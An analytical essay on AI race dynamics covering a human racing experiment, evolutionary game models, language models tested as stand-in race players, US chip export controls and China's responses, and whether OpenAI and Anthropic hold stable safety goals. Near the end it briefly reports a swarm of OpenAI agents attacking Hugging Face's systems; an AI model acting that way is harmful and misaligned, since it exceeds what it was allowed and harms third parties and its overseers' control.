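In May 2024, before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses, the main one being that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%. But from the second round on, players chose Unsafe about equally often, 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. These figures are consistent with a true difference of up to about six percentage points in either direction, or somewhat more after allowing for paired players' influence on each other, but not with a collapse in Unsafe play.

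The other registered hypotheses concerned attitudes to risk. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The gamble a player picked did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The 10% version came after the first results. Its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which is significantly more often in a simple comparison but not in regressions that include players' characteristics. The three versions ran one after another with different players. South Africans made up 69% of players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version, so the groups may have differed in more than the risk they faced.

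### Copying the rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. They did not commit to these exploratory analyses in advance, so some of the patterns could be due to chance. In the regressions below, a positive coefficient means a higher chance of choosing Unsafe. For example, a coefficient of 0.83 would raise a 50% chance to 70%.

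| Predictor of choosing Unsafe | One effect per predictor | Effects that depend on the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe last round | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | 0.065 (not significant) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Player chose Unsafe last round | 0.007 (not significant) | −0.193 (not significant) |
| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.207 (p < 0.1) | 0.217 (p < 0.1) |
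| Maximum risk of 60% instead of 10% | −0.123 (not significant) | −0.132 (not significant) |
| Maximum risk of 90% instead of 10% | −0.188 (not significant) | −0.191 (not significant) |

The rival's last move is the clearest predictor of a player's choice, but the size of the estimate depends on the method. In a regression of the preregistered type, which includes a separate baseline for each pair, the coefficient on the rival's last move is 0.28 (p = 0.057). In the same regression, players who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again (−0.62). This method may understate copying, because when two players become alike by copying each other, the pair's baseline can absorb the similarity as if it were a fixed trait.

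The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players chose Safe in the last round. When both chose Unsafe, the same regression implies about +0.2, so players who were ahead were more inclined to choose Unsafe. If position has a single effect in all situations, that effect is close to zero. A lead also partly reflects past Unsafe moves, so the effect of being ahead is hard to separate from the habits that put a player there.

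Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. As they acknowledge, their experiment cannot show that competition caused the Unsafe play, because every player had a rival and the prize never changed. A version in which each player faced a computer programmed to switch from Unsafe to Safe at a random moment would show how much people slow down when a competitor does. Fudenberg and Koh's optimism and much of Gan's pessimism depend on this response.

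### Imitation instead of calculation

If people don't calculate their best move, a model might do better without assuming that they do. In evolutionary models, strategies spread because players copy whoever is doing well. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, imagine a large population of developers who meet in pairs to race. From time to time, one developer compares its payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

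1 / (1 + exp(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

The parameter β is the strength of selection. When β is 0, a developer has a 50% chance of copying another, whatever the two earn. When β is large, developers almost always copy those who earn more than they do and almost never copy those who earn less.

Suppose the race is so short that only the final prize matters. Unsafe developers are s times as fast as safe ones, but lose everything with probability p. Measured per unit of time, with a prize of 1, the payoffs are:

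- two safe developers: 1/2 each
- a safe developer against an unsafe one: 0
- an unsafe developer against a safe one: s(1 − p)
- two unsafe developers: s(1 − p)/2 each

Developers are better off if all are safe when 1/2 is more than s(1 − p)/2, or p is above 1 − 1/s. But safety spreads by imitation only if it earns more in a population split evenly between the two strategies. This requires 1/2 + 0 to be more than s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)/2, so p must be above 1 − 1/(3s).

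If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers would do better if all were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe. In a short race, Han and colleagues see a case for regulation only in this range. They argue that enforcing safety below 33% would reduce social welfare, but they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff and leave out harm to everyone else. A newer model, *Trust or Check?* (2026), adds users who decide how closely to monitor an AI system, and finds that without such monitoring, companies can shift growing risks onto users.

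Imitation can also determine which equilibrium players reach, which maximisation often does not. Between 67% and 78%, the short race is a stag hunt, and imitation favours the unsafe outcome. In general, imitation favours the safe outcome of a stag hunt only if the trust needed, L / (G + L), is below 50%.

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that, in a modelled race, punishing all unsafe behaviour suppresses useful innovation when risks are low. Punishing it only when developers have voluntarily committed to safety avoids most of this problem. The White House accord contains such commitments but no penalties.

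The population is hard to define for frontier AI. The process needs many races, so that developers can see which strategies win and copy them, but there are only a few frontier developers and perhaps only one race to AGI. The researcher must also decide what counts as success, so goals remain in the model as the standard by which developers choose whom to copy. A policy will have different effects if developers copy the company with the highest market value than if they copy the one with the best safety record.

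Fernández Domingos and Han fitted an evolutionary model with four strategies to their experiment: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. When selection is strong (β = 2), nearly everyone in the model chooses Unsafe at maximum risks of 10% and 60% and Safe at 90%, which is not what people did. The best fit has a β of 0.01 and a 5% chance of switching strategy at random. At that β, a player who sees someone earning 50 units more copies them only 62% of the time.

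This fit is weak evidence that people imitate success. Players who picked one of the four strategies at random would choose Unsafe half the time, close to the observed 56% to 64%. Fernández Domingos and Han also chose the four strategies after seeing how people played. The 10% version is a partial exception, because they added it to test the revised model's prediction of a clearer difference at low risk. The difference went in the predicted direction, though the doubts about who took part still apply.

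### Language models in the same race

Language models are cheaper to recruit than people, and a researcher can tell them to act as chief executives or presidents. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic into the same two-player race, with each model playing both companies. For five of them, the share of Unsafe moves at each maximum risk can be set beside the human results and the strong-selection version of the evolutionary model:

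| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model, strong selection | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People, from round 2 | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe in 22% of the first five rounds and Claude Opus 5 in 33%. Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the risk was lowest and almost never when it was highest.

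A forecaster who wanted a stand-in for people would probably pick GPT-5.4-nano, whose averages are the closest. But Pham and colleagues also trained a statistical program to predict each player's next move, and measured how much it relied on different facts about the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the program's reliance for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. For Claude Sonnet 5 it was 51%, although that model is far more cautious than people on average. If the government slowed one developer, a forecast from GPT-5.4-nano would therefore miss most of the effect on its rivals, and one from Sonnet 5 would start from the wrong level. (Even for people, these facts predicted little. The program's balanced accuracy was 54%, where guessing gives 50%.)

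The models also vary much less than people do. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, but the two Claude models almost always followed one of just two.

Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the models' prompt describing the executive's attitude to risk, in six versions. Switching from the most cautious version to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with play. A researcher who tells a model to act as a bold chief executive has therefore largely set the goal that the simulation was meant to reveal.

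Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game at all. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not one of the seven. Its accuracy depended on the task:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Payoff from a single round | 100% |
| Recalling the rules | 97% |
| Scoring a finished race | 53% |
| Working out the current state of the race | 37% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22% |
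| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

A model can thus recite the rules and return plausible moves without being able to tell who is ahead. Small changes of wording also affected play. The researchers gave Qwen the same rules in different stories, and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories changed its play compared with a plain description, in one case by 34 percentage points, but only when P meant Safe. Qwen failed the comprehension test for this version, so its moves are not evidence of any strategy. Larger models may well do better, but these tests do not show whether the seven models in the main comparison understood the race.

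A forecaster could correct for differences between companies' models if each company's models behaved consistently, but the evidence for this is mixed. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in which Google's model was ruthless and OpenAI's were highly cooperative. In the modelled race, Google's models were again the most aggressive, but the two OpenAI models differed widely. One played Unsafe in 17% of the first five rounds and the other in 54%.

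Other researchers have used language models to represent states. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) had eight models play 3,604 games of bargaining over Greenland, but had no people play the same game for comparison. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) states that it does not aim to show that models behave as people or states do. For now, such simulations are better suited to finding flaws in an experiment before people take part than to predicting what a developer or a government will do. They are more directly relevant where governments take advice from models, and *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* warns that an advisory system built entirely on GPT models would reflect a single geopolitical outlook.

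### From online volunteers to executives

The human results show that people can know the rules and payoffs of a race and still not respond to risk as someone maximising their expected payoff would, but they do not show why. A player who chose Unsafe at a maximum risk of 90% may have miscalculated. Because the experiment set players' payoffs but not their preferences, the player may instead have cared more about winning than about a prize worth £2.

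Executives might calculate better than the players, since they have staff to do it and far more at stake. They also answer to boards and investors, whom the game leaves out. The game also can't show how much weight a developer gives to harming others, because only the winner suffers a setback. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. If so, a setback that hurts only the winner would be a fair approximation of some accidents. It is still a poor approximation of the catastrophes in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, which also hit firms that have dropped out.

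Research in politics provides some evidence on whether ordinary people are a reasonable substitute for decision-makers. Joshua Kertzer compared experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and the public, and found that the effects differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons. However, Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, point out that most of these experiments may have had no effect on either group. If so, the two groups would look alike in those experiments even if they would react differently to something that mattered to them.

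The nearest equivalent for AI is *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game designed to show decision-makers what they might face. Teams play governments and technology companies, commit to their moves without seeing the other teams' moves, and divide their research effort among possible advances in AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collected the reflections of three senior facilitators on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. It found that companies usually ended up racing, "with firms emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally" (quoted in Axios, *Seeing the future of AI*, 2025).

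The game is closer to the real setting than a choice between two buttons, because players can negotiate, make promises and break them. But the facilitators did not vary one condition at a time, as they would in a controlled experiment, and the evidence is what they remember and consider important. The designers also built the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so players who raced may have been following the scenario. The gap between what teams told governments and what they did is more informative, since it suggests a way real companies' statements could mislead a forecaster.

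## How Chinese firms and the Chinese government responded to export controls

Chinese firms and officials have faced real stakes under US export controls for decades, unlike players in an experiment, whose stakes are invented. Their responses can be compared with what the trade models assume. The best-measured case predates the AI race.

### The China Rule of 2007

In June 2007 the United States began requiring a licence to export certain goods with civilian uses if the seller knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would put them to military use. Many American exporters could not tell which Chinese companies had military ties, so they avoided the sales.

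A draft of the rule listed 77 product groups. After public comments, officials dropped 18 and kept 59, including semiconductors. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled groups before 2007 with firms that had imported some of the 18 dropped groups but none of the 59. They measure how much more the first set of firms changed after the rule than the second. For example, if 12% of each set applied for patents beforehand, and 20% of the first and 17% of the second did so afterwards, the method would attribute to the rule a three-percentage-point increase in the share of firms applying for patents.

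| Outcome, to 2013 | Change relative to comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the US | −89.5% |
| Controlled goods imported from anywhere | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |
| Domestic suppliers' patent applications related to controlled goods | +361% |

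Chinese firms lost most of their American supplies, did not fully replace them from other countries, and did more research. Private firms account for most of the increase in research.

### What the comparison assumes

The method works only if the two sets of firms would have changed by the same amount without the rule. But when officials chose which 18 goods to drop, their first criterion was military usefulness, so the goods they kept mattered more to an army. If the Chinese government was increasing its support for such technology after 2007 anyway, the comparison would wrongly attribute the effects of that support to the American rule. Liu and colleagues find no sign that research or patenting at the two sets of firms was diverging before 2007, which supports the comparison but cannot rule out a change that began around the same time.

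They also matched each affected firm with a comparison firm of similar size, growth and research record. The patent results still held in this comparison, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

Another weakness of the 49.1% estimate is that it depends on the units of measurement. About two-thirds of the firms reported no research spending in a typical year before the rule, so Liu and colleagues use a transformation that behaves like a logarithm for large amounts but accepts zeros. Under this transformation, a rise from zero to a million yuan counts as a larger increase if spending is recorded in yuan than if it is recorded in thousands of yuan. Using units a thousand times smaller would raise the estimate from 49% to roughly 90%, with no change in firms' behavior. The share of firms doing any research rose by 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 32%,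 and this result is more robust.

The 361% increase for suppliers is from a very low base. Every hundred suppliers had been filing about two related patent applications a year, and the increase added about seven. The suppliers' total patenting did not rise detectably. Since the records of who sold to whom begin only in 2014, Liu and colleagues had to apply that year's network to the whole period. The estimate is probably too high, because a company that had developed a good substitute for an American part by 2014 was more likely to be in that network than one that had tried and failed.

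Patents are also a poor measure of capability. An application shows that a firm claims to have invented something new, but not whether the invention works as well as the American part it replaces or can be made in volume. Liu and colleagues found that granted patents rose too. Since 2008, Chinese law has barred patents on anything already known at home or abroad, so plain copying is an unlikely explanation, but a firm can still patent a new way to make a worse component. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting improvements in technology.

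### More research and worse technology

Ma and colleagues' trade model predicts that export controls increase research in most of the targeted Chinese sectors but lower the level of Chinese technology, because firms learn less from American goods. The 2007 study confirms the increase in research but does not measure whether technology falls.

Suppose a firm's products improve by 10% a year, with six percentage points coming from its own research and four from what its engineers learn from American parts. If the firm loses access to those parts and increases its research by 49%, its products will improve by only about 9% a year, even if the results grow in proportion to the research. They would improve faster than before only if the firm's own research had supplied more than about two-thirds of the original improvement. Nobody has measured that share for the firms in the study.

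Ma and colleagues compare forecasts of a whole economy with and without controls, whereas Liu and colleagues compare some Chinese firms with others. Any loss of knowledge that affected both groups of firms equally would not show up in Liu and colleagues' results.

The studies agree less about why research rises. In the trade model, Chinese firms do more research because they sell more once American competitors leave. The firms cut off in 2007 sold less but still did more research. This looks more like Park's model, in which a customer that loses its supplier pays to develop another. The domestic suppliers fit the trade model better, because their foreign competitors had left. A model that ties every firm's research to its sales would therefore wrongly predict how much research the firms hit hardest by a new control would do.

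### Chip controls since 2022

The controls on AI chips have no equivalent of the 18 dropped products. The rules cover every advanced chip, and they changed repeatedly while AI was developing very fast. Supporters and critics mostly argue from trends in computing power, chipmaking and the quality of Chinese models.

Chinese companies have much more American computing power than the export rules suggest. Overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing available to them, according to an analyst cited by Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have also reached China itself. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. The figures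 can differ because Taiwan records where it ships its servers, while China records where its imports were made. Some of these servers are unrestricted, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia are so expensive that many must contain AI chips.

The controls' supporters have their best evidence in chipmaking. A Hudson Institute analysis finds that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027, and that Huawei's latest chip is still behind one that Nvidia launched in 2022. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC, the largest Chinese chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity and that DeepSeek and other buyers wait more than a year for the newest chips. The ban on selling China the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines is a plausible cause. But the ratio between Nvidia's and Huawei's performance also grows whenever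 Nvidia improves its chips faster, even if nothing changes in China.

Critics of the controls point to Huawei's recovery. After losing access to American technology in 2019, it released a phone in 2023 with an advanced chip made by SMIC. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). An analyst cited by Kok and colleagues estimates that its share was 55% by 2025. Huang lobbied for permission to sell, so he had reason to blame the controls. Defenders of the controls usually reply that the Chinese government has been funding a domestic chip industry since 2014, as FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours controls, points out. Some of Huawei's progress would have happened anyway. The earlier funding also makes it harder to show that the controls delayed China,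 because that requires knowing how fast China would have moved without them. Macchiavelli, in *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says there is little or no evidence on the size of such side effects.

Chinese AI models trail American ones by only a few months, according to Bloomfield and Gordon. Chinese developers built these models partly with American chips, which they stockpiled when the rules were loose or rented abroad. The short lag is therefore evidence that the controls had gaps, but it is little evidence of what Chinese developers could do with Chinese chips alone.

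Chip prices in China are an ambiguous measure of the effect of American export controls, because Chinese policy can also raise them. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that by the end of October 2026 a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan in China, about three times as much as a year earlier. Washington had by then approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing was withholding import approval, which caused much of the scarcity.

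The clearest evidence may come from a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres outside the United States now need an American licence to provide Chinese clients with significant computing power. Tencent said reduced access could lengthen the development of a future AI model, and Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term data centre plans. These warnings are fairly credible because companies usually prefer to reassure investors, but they are still predictions.

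### The chips that China refused

Trade models usually assume that Chinese buyers want the best chips they can afford. This implies that they will buy fewer chips when the US government imposes a ban and more when it lifts one. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay just within US export limits, provided a test of this prediction.

| Date | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Washington permits the H20 | Companies buy hundreds of thousands, worth $12–15 billion |
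| April 2025 | Washington bans it | Companies lose access |
| July 2025 | Washington says it will allow sales under licence | Authorities then tell companies not to buy, citing security |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Washington opens the way for the H200, a stronger chip | Authorities withhold permission |
| May 2026 | Washington has approved ten buyers | By mid-May nobody has bought any |
| July 2026 | | Beijing plans to allow limited purchases |
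| August 2026 | | ByteDance and Tencent receive 10,000 each |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping and gives no reason | Beijing still withholds approval for large imports |

Only the first half of the prediction was right. According to Brookings, Nvidia sold no H20s after the ban ended.

The evidence on the H200 is less consistent. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China 2.4 billion dollars' worth of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter to 25 October. AsiaOne's sources say that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. If the sales figure covered all of these chips, they would have cost about 4,000 dollars each, a small fraction of the real price. Either the count is too high or most of the stockpile came from sales outside that figure. In either case, Beijing was keeping out chips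 that Chinese companies wanted. After Nvidia stopped shipping, low sales were no longer evidence about China's response.

### A goal or a fear

Brookings suggests several reasons for the Chinese government's refusals. Officials may value a domestic chip industry more than slightly better AI models today. They may expect Washington to cut off any chip that proves useful, as it did with the H20. They may think domestic chips are good enough, or care more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best model.

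A government might refuse American chips because it fears being cut off or because it wants its own industry, and the two motives are easy to confuse. In an invented example, a country that uses American chips gets a benefit of 10 this year and 10 next year, or nothing next year if Washington cuts it off. With domestic chips it gets 6 this year and 9 next year, as they improve. If q is the chance of a cut-off, American chips are worth 20 − 10q and domestic chips are worth 15. A government that cares only about computing power should refuse American chips if q is above 50%. A government that also puts a value of 6 on having its own industry should refuse them even if q is zero. Both governments refuse when q is above 50%, but a believable promise of long-term supply would win over only the first, so a forecaster needs to know which motive China's government has.

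China's treatment of foreign payment companies gives some support to the second explanation, since protecting an infant industry seems to have been a sufficient reason to exclude them. According to Brookings, China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments from the early 2000s while a Chinese network grew. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard still did not process a domestic payment there until 2024.

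Beijing later admitted some H200s, and its terms for doing so are more informative than its refusals. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that companies had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, and cites analysts who describe the aim as easing a shortage of computing power for training while Chinese chipmakers catch up. Officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running finished models, which is less demanding than training. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

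That last condition is hard to explain by fear of a cut-off, because chips in a foreign data centre are at least as exposed to American pressure as chips in Shanghai. It makes more sense if the government was protecting the home market for Chinese chipmakers, or if it really did worry about the security of using American chips in China. Both would be goals in their own right, and a model where China simply buys the best chips it can afford includes neither.

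Chinese buyers responded in different ways. Companies paid triple prices for H200 servers and bought small quantities through intermediaries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that the American rules allow. A university with close military ties bought H200s in October, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Companies have another reason to want Nvidia's chips, because Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, competes with several of them in cloud computing and AI. The usual assumption therefore describes the companies fairly well, but it leaves out a government with other goals and the power to overrule them.

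### Why one response may not predict the next

A forecaster using the 2007 study to predict the response to the chip controls would have correctly expected Chinese firms to put more effort into substitutes, but the response differed in other ways. After 2007, purchases from other countries did not make up for the lost American goods. After the recent chip controls, Chinese firms turned to suppliers outside the United States, including Chinese ones, according to Federal Reserve research that Bloomfield and Gordon cite. Private firms led the response in 2007, whereas in 2025 the government decided whether companies could buy at all. The recent controls also cover chipmaking machines, so they obstruct the kind of substitution that the 2007 rule encouraged.

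The H20 shows that lifting a ban may not undo its effects. By July 2025 Chinese officials had seen Washington permit a chip and then ban it once companies depended on it, which gave them a new reason to expect another ban. Expectations of that kind drove the response in Lucas's example of the investment tax credit. Sales also now needed export licences, and *Back & Forth 5* mentions reports that companies got them in exchange for a share of their export revenue.

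Assuming that the refusals would continue did not work for long either. On 17 June 2026 Brookings concluded that China's authorities would not let companies use American chips even if they wanted to, and that American firms had no prospect of regaining their old position. Reports emerged three weeks later that Beijing would let some companies buy H200s. Brookings may still be right that American firms will not regain their dominance, but it treated a refusal under one set of conditions as a fixed rule. A shortage of computing power for training was enough to change Beijing's decision.

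The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres raises the same difficulty. Since 2022, Chinese companies have responded to tighter chip controls by renting more computing power abroad, which the new rule restricts. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the computing power available to them abroad to nearly triple by the end of 2027. Companies could now buy smuggled chips, buy more from Huawei, or press Beijing to release the H200s in Hong Kong. The record from 2022 to 2025 contains little evidence about which they will choose when renting is no longer easy.

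## Whether developers and governments hold the fixed goals the models assign them

Trade models left out some of what China's government wanted, and race models could be wrong about developers and the United States for the same reason. Most race models assume that a developer wants to win, fears losing its own business in a catastrophe, and cares little or nothing about anyone else.

A mistake about developers' goals can change a forecast a great deal. In Gan's model, three labs of this kind put 50% of their computing power into research. If each lab gave harm to the public as much weight as the loss of its own business, a month's delay would be worth twice as much to it, and the hurdle would fall from 8.25% a month to about 4.1%. Interpolating between Gan's results gives a research share of about 7%.

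Developers have published a good deal about what they want, and some have since changed their policies, but this doesn't prove that their goals have changed. A company that was only willing to pause alongside its rivals will drop a promise to pause once it stops expecting them to join in. To tell such a company from one whose goal has changed, a forecaster can check whether it still takes inexpensive safety measures that don't depend on rivals, or wait to see whether it returns to its old behaviour once rivals are willing to join in.

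### OpenAI's changes of form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose founders wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, kept it under the non-profit's control, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In October 2025 it removed the cap and turned that company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the board.

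OpenAI has said that it took these steps because its mission, though unchanged, came to cost far more to pursue than donors would give. This explanation fits the timing well, but it does less to explain a change of wording in OpenAI's tax filings. In the filing for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", again unconstrained by financial return. The filing for 2024 omits both the word "safely" and the clause about returns. A need for investors is a reason to drop the clause, but not the word. Still, the change is thin evidence, because the new text closely follows a mission statement that OpenAI had used elsewhere since 2018.

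The attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI's 2025 conversion go ahead on terms that require its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. If the directors comply, OpenAI has one objective for safety decisions and another for everything else, which none of the race models allows for. Fortune (2026) quotes an observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement because its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. OpenAI could again point to its need for capital. If it did, a forecaster might do better to treat growth as part of the goal.

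### What Anthropic's directors must balance

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Willison (2026) reports that its 2021 certificate of incorporation referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead. That purpose is compatible with almost any speed of development. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public purpose.

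A duty to balance interests becomes an objective only when somebody sets the weights. Suppose delaying a model by a month would cost shareholders $1 billion and spare other people $3 billion of harm. Directors should delay the model if they give a dollar of harm to others more than a third of the weight of a dollar lost by shareholders, and otherwise release it. Directors could say they had balanced the interests whichever they chose.

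A forecaster needs to know who the directors answer to. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its legal form permits directors to consider the public but gives them no incentive to do so. It therefore created a trust of five people with no financial stake in the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors, and shareholders elect another three in an election where the founders control 50.1% of the votes. The trust also nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. In a dispute between the trust and the founders, the deciding vote could therefore belong to someone acceptable to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

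Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should find out whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target. The answer would also help forecasters, who can see how the directors weigh the mission against revenue only when the two conflict.

### The end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's 2023 policy on catastrophic risks committed it to stop developing and deploying stronger models if it could not make them acceptably safe. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turned some of the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic no longer promises to follow alone. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added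 that this had not happened yet, so it was acting on what it expected rivals to do.

This is how a player in a stag hunt reasons, and there is some evidence that Anthropic had always reasoned this way. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy contained an escape clause, which at first applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any rival about to reach one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The promise to pause was therefore conditional from the start, although many readers had taken it to be binding. Anthropic may have widened the clause because its goal had weakened or because it had learned more about its rivals.

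Williams and Freund also list commitments that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability. They consider these relatively small burdens, so competition is a poor excuse for omitting them. However, Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised a significant effort to match any rival's more effective ones at a comparable cost. Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons unrelated to competition. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and some of the strictest security measures may be impossible for any company to achieve alone.

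A board member described Anthropic's new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows the Sirens' song will change what he wants. A pause pledge can similarly protect a company from its own later goals. Dropping the pledge makes a future change of goal more dangerous, even if Anthropic's goal was the same in February 2026 as in 2023.

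### The calls to slow down

Seven months later, Amodei called for slower progress. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems. A slowdown had made little sense to him in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. All of this is consistent with his goal staying the same while his information changed.

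Amodei's plan is also consistent with self-interest. A company that has fallen behind gains from a general slowdown, and Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in three months. Anthropic committed to only one of the plan's three steps without waiting for others, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as a statement that Anthropic will not slow down alone and that its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. In September, Amodei had written that such self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". The selfish firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model would also ask for a common limit while they raced.

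Restraint that sets a developer back would be better evidence of its goals. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. How much this reveals depends on how long the delay was and how far it set Anthropic back.

Future decisions could separate the two explanations more clearly:

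| Situation | If the original goal still holds | If the goal has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Investors object to OpenAI's safety terms | OpenAI keeps the terms and accepts a lower share price | It asks the attorneys general to loosen them |
| Rivals adopt the safeguards that Anthropic now only recommends | Anthropic adopts them too | It finds new reasons not to |
| A company that has asked for a speed limit takes a clear lead | It still asks for the limit | It loses interest |

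Anthropic's policy makes the second of these easier to check because it includes commitments that apply when the company is confident other developers are doing the same.

### American chip policy, 2022 to 2026

The American government's conduct is harder to explain with a single goal. Its main decisions on AI exports were:

| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden administration restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China | Tighter |
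| October 2023 | It extends the limits to slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with them | Tighter |
| January 2025 | It issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which would limit chip exports to most of the world | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Trump administration blocks Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | It announces the end of the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | It agrees to allow the H20, then asks for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
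| December 2025–January 2026 | It opens the way for the stronger H200, with a 25% charge and a cap on volume | Looser |
| February 2026 | It withdraws a draft rule on global chip sales | No new limits |
| June 2026 | It requires licences before Anthropic can provide its two best models to any foreigner | Tighter |
| November 2026 | It requires licences for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

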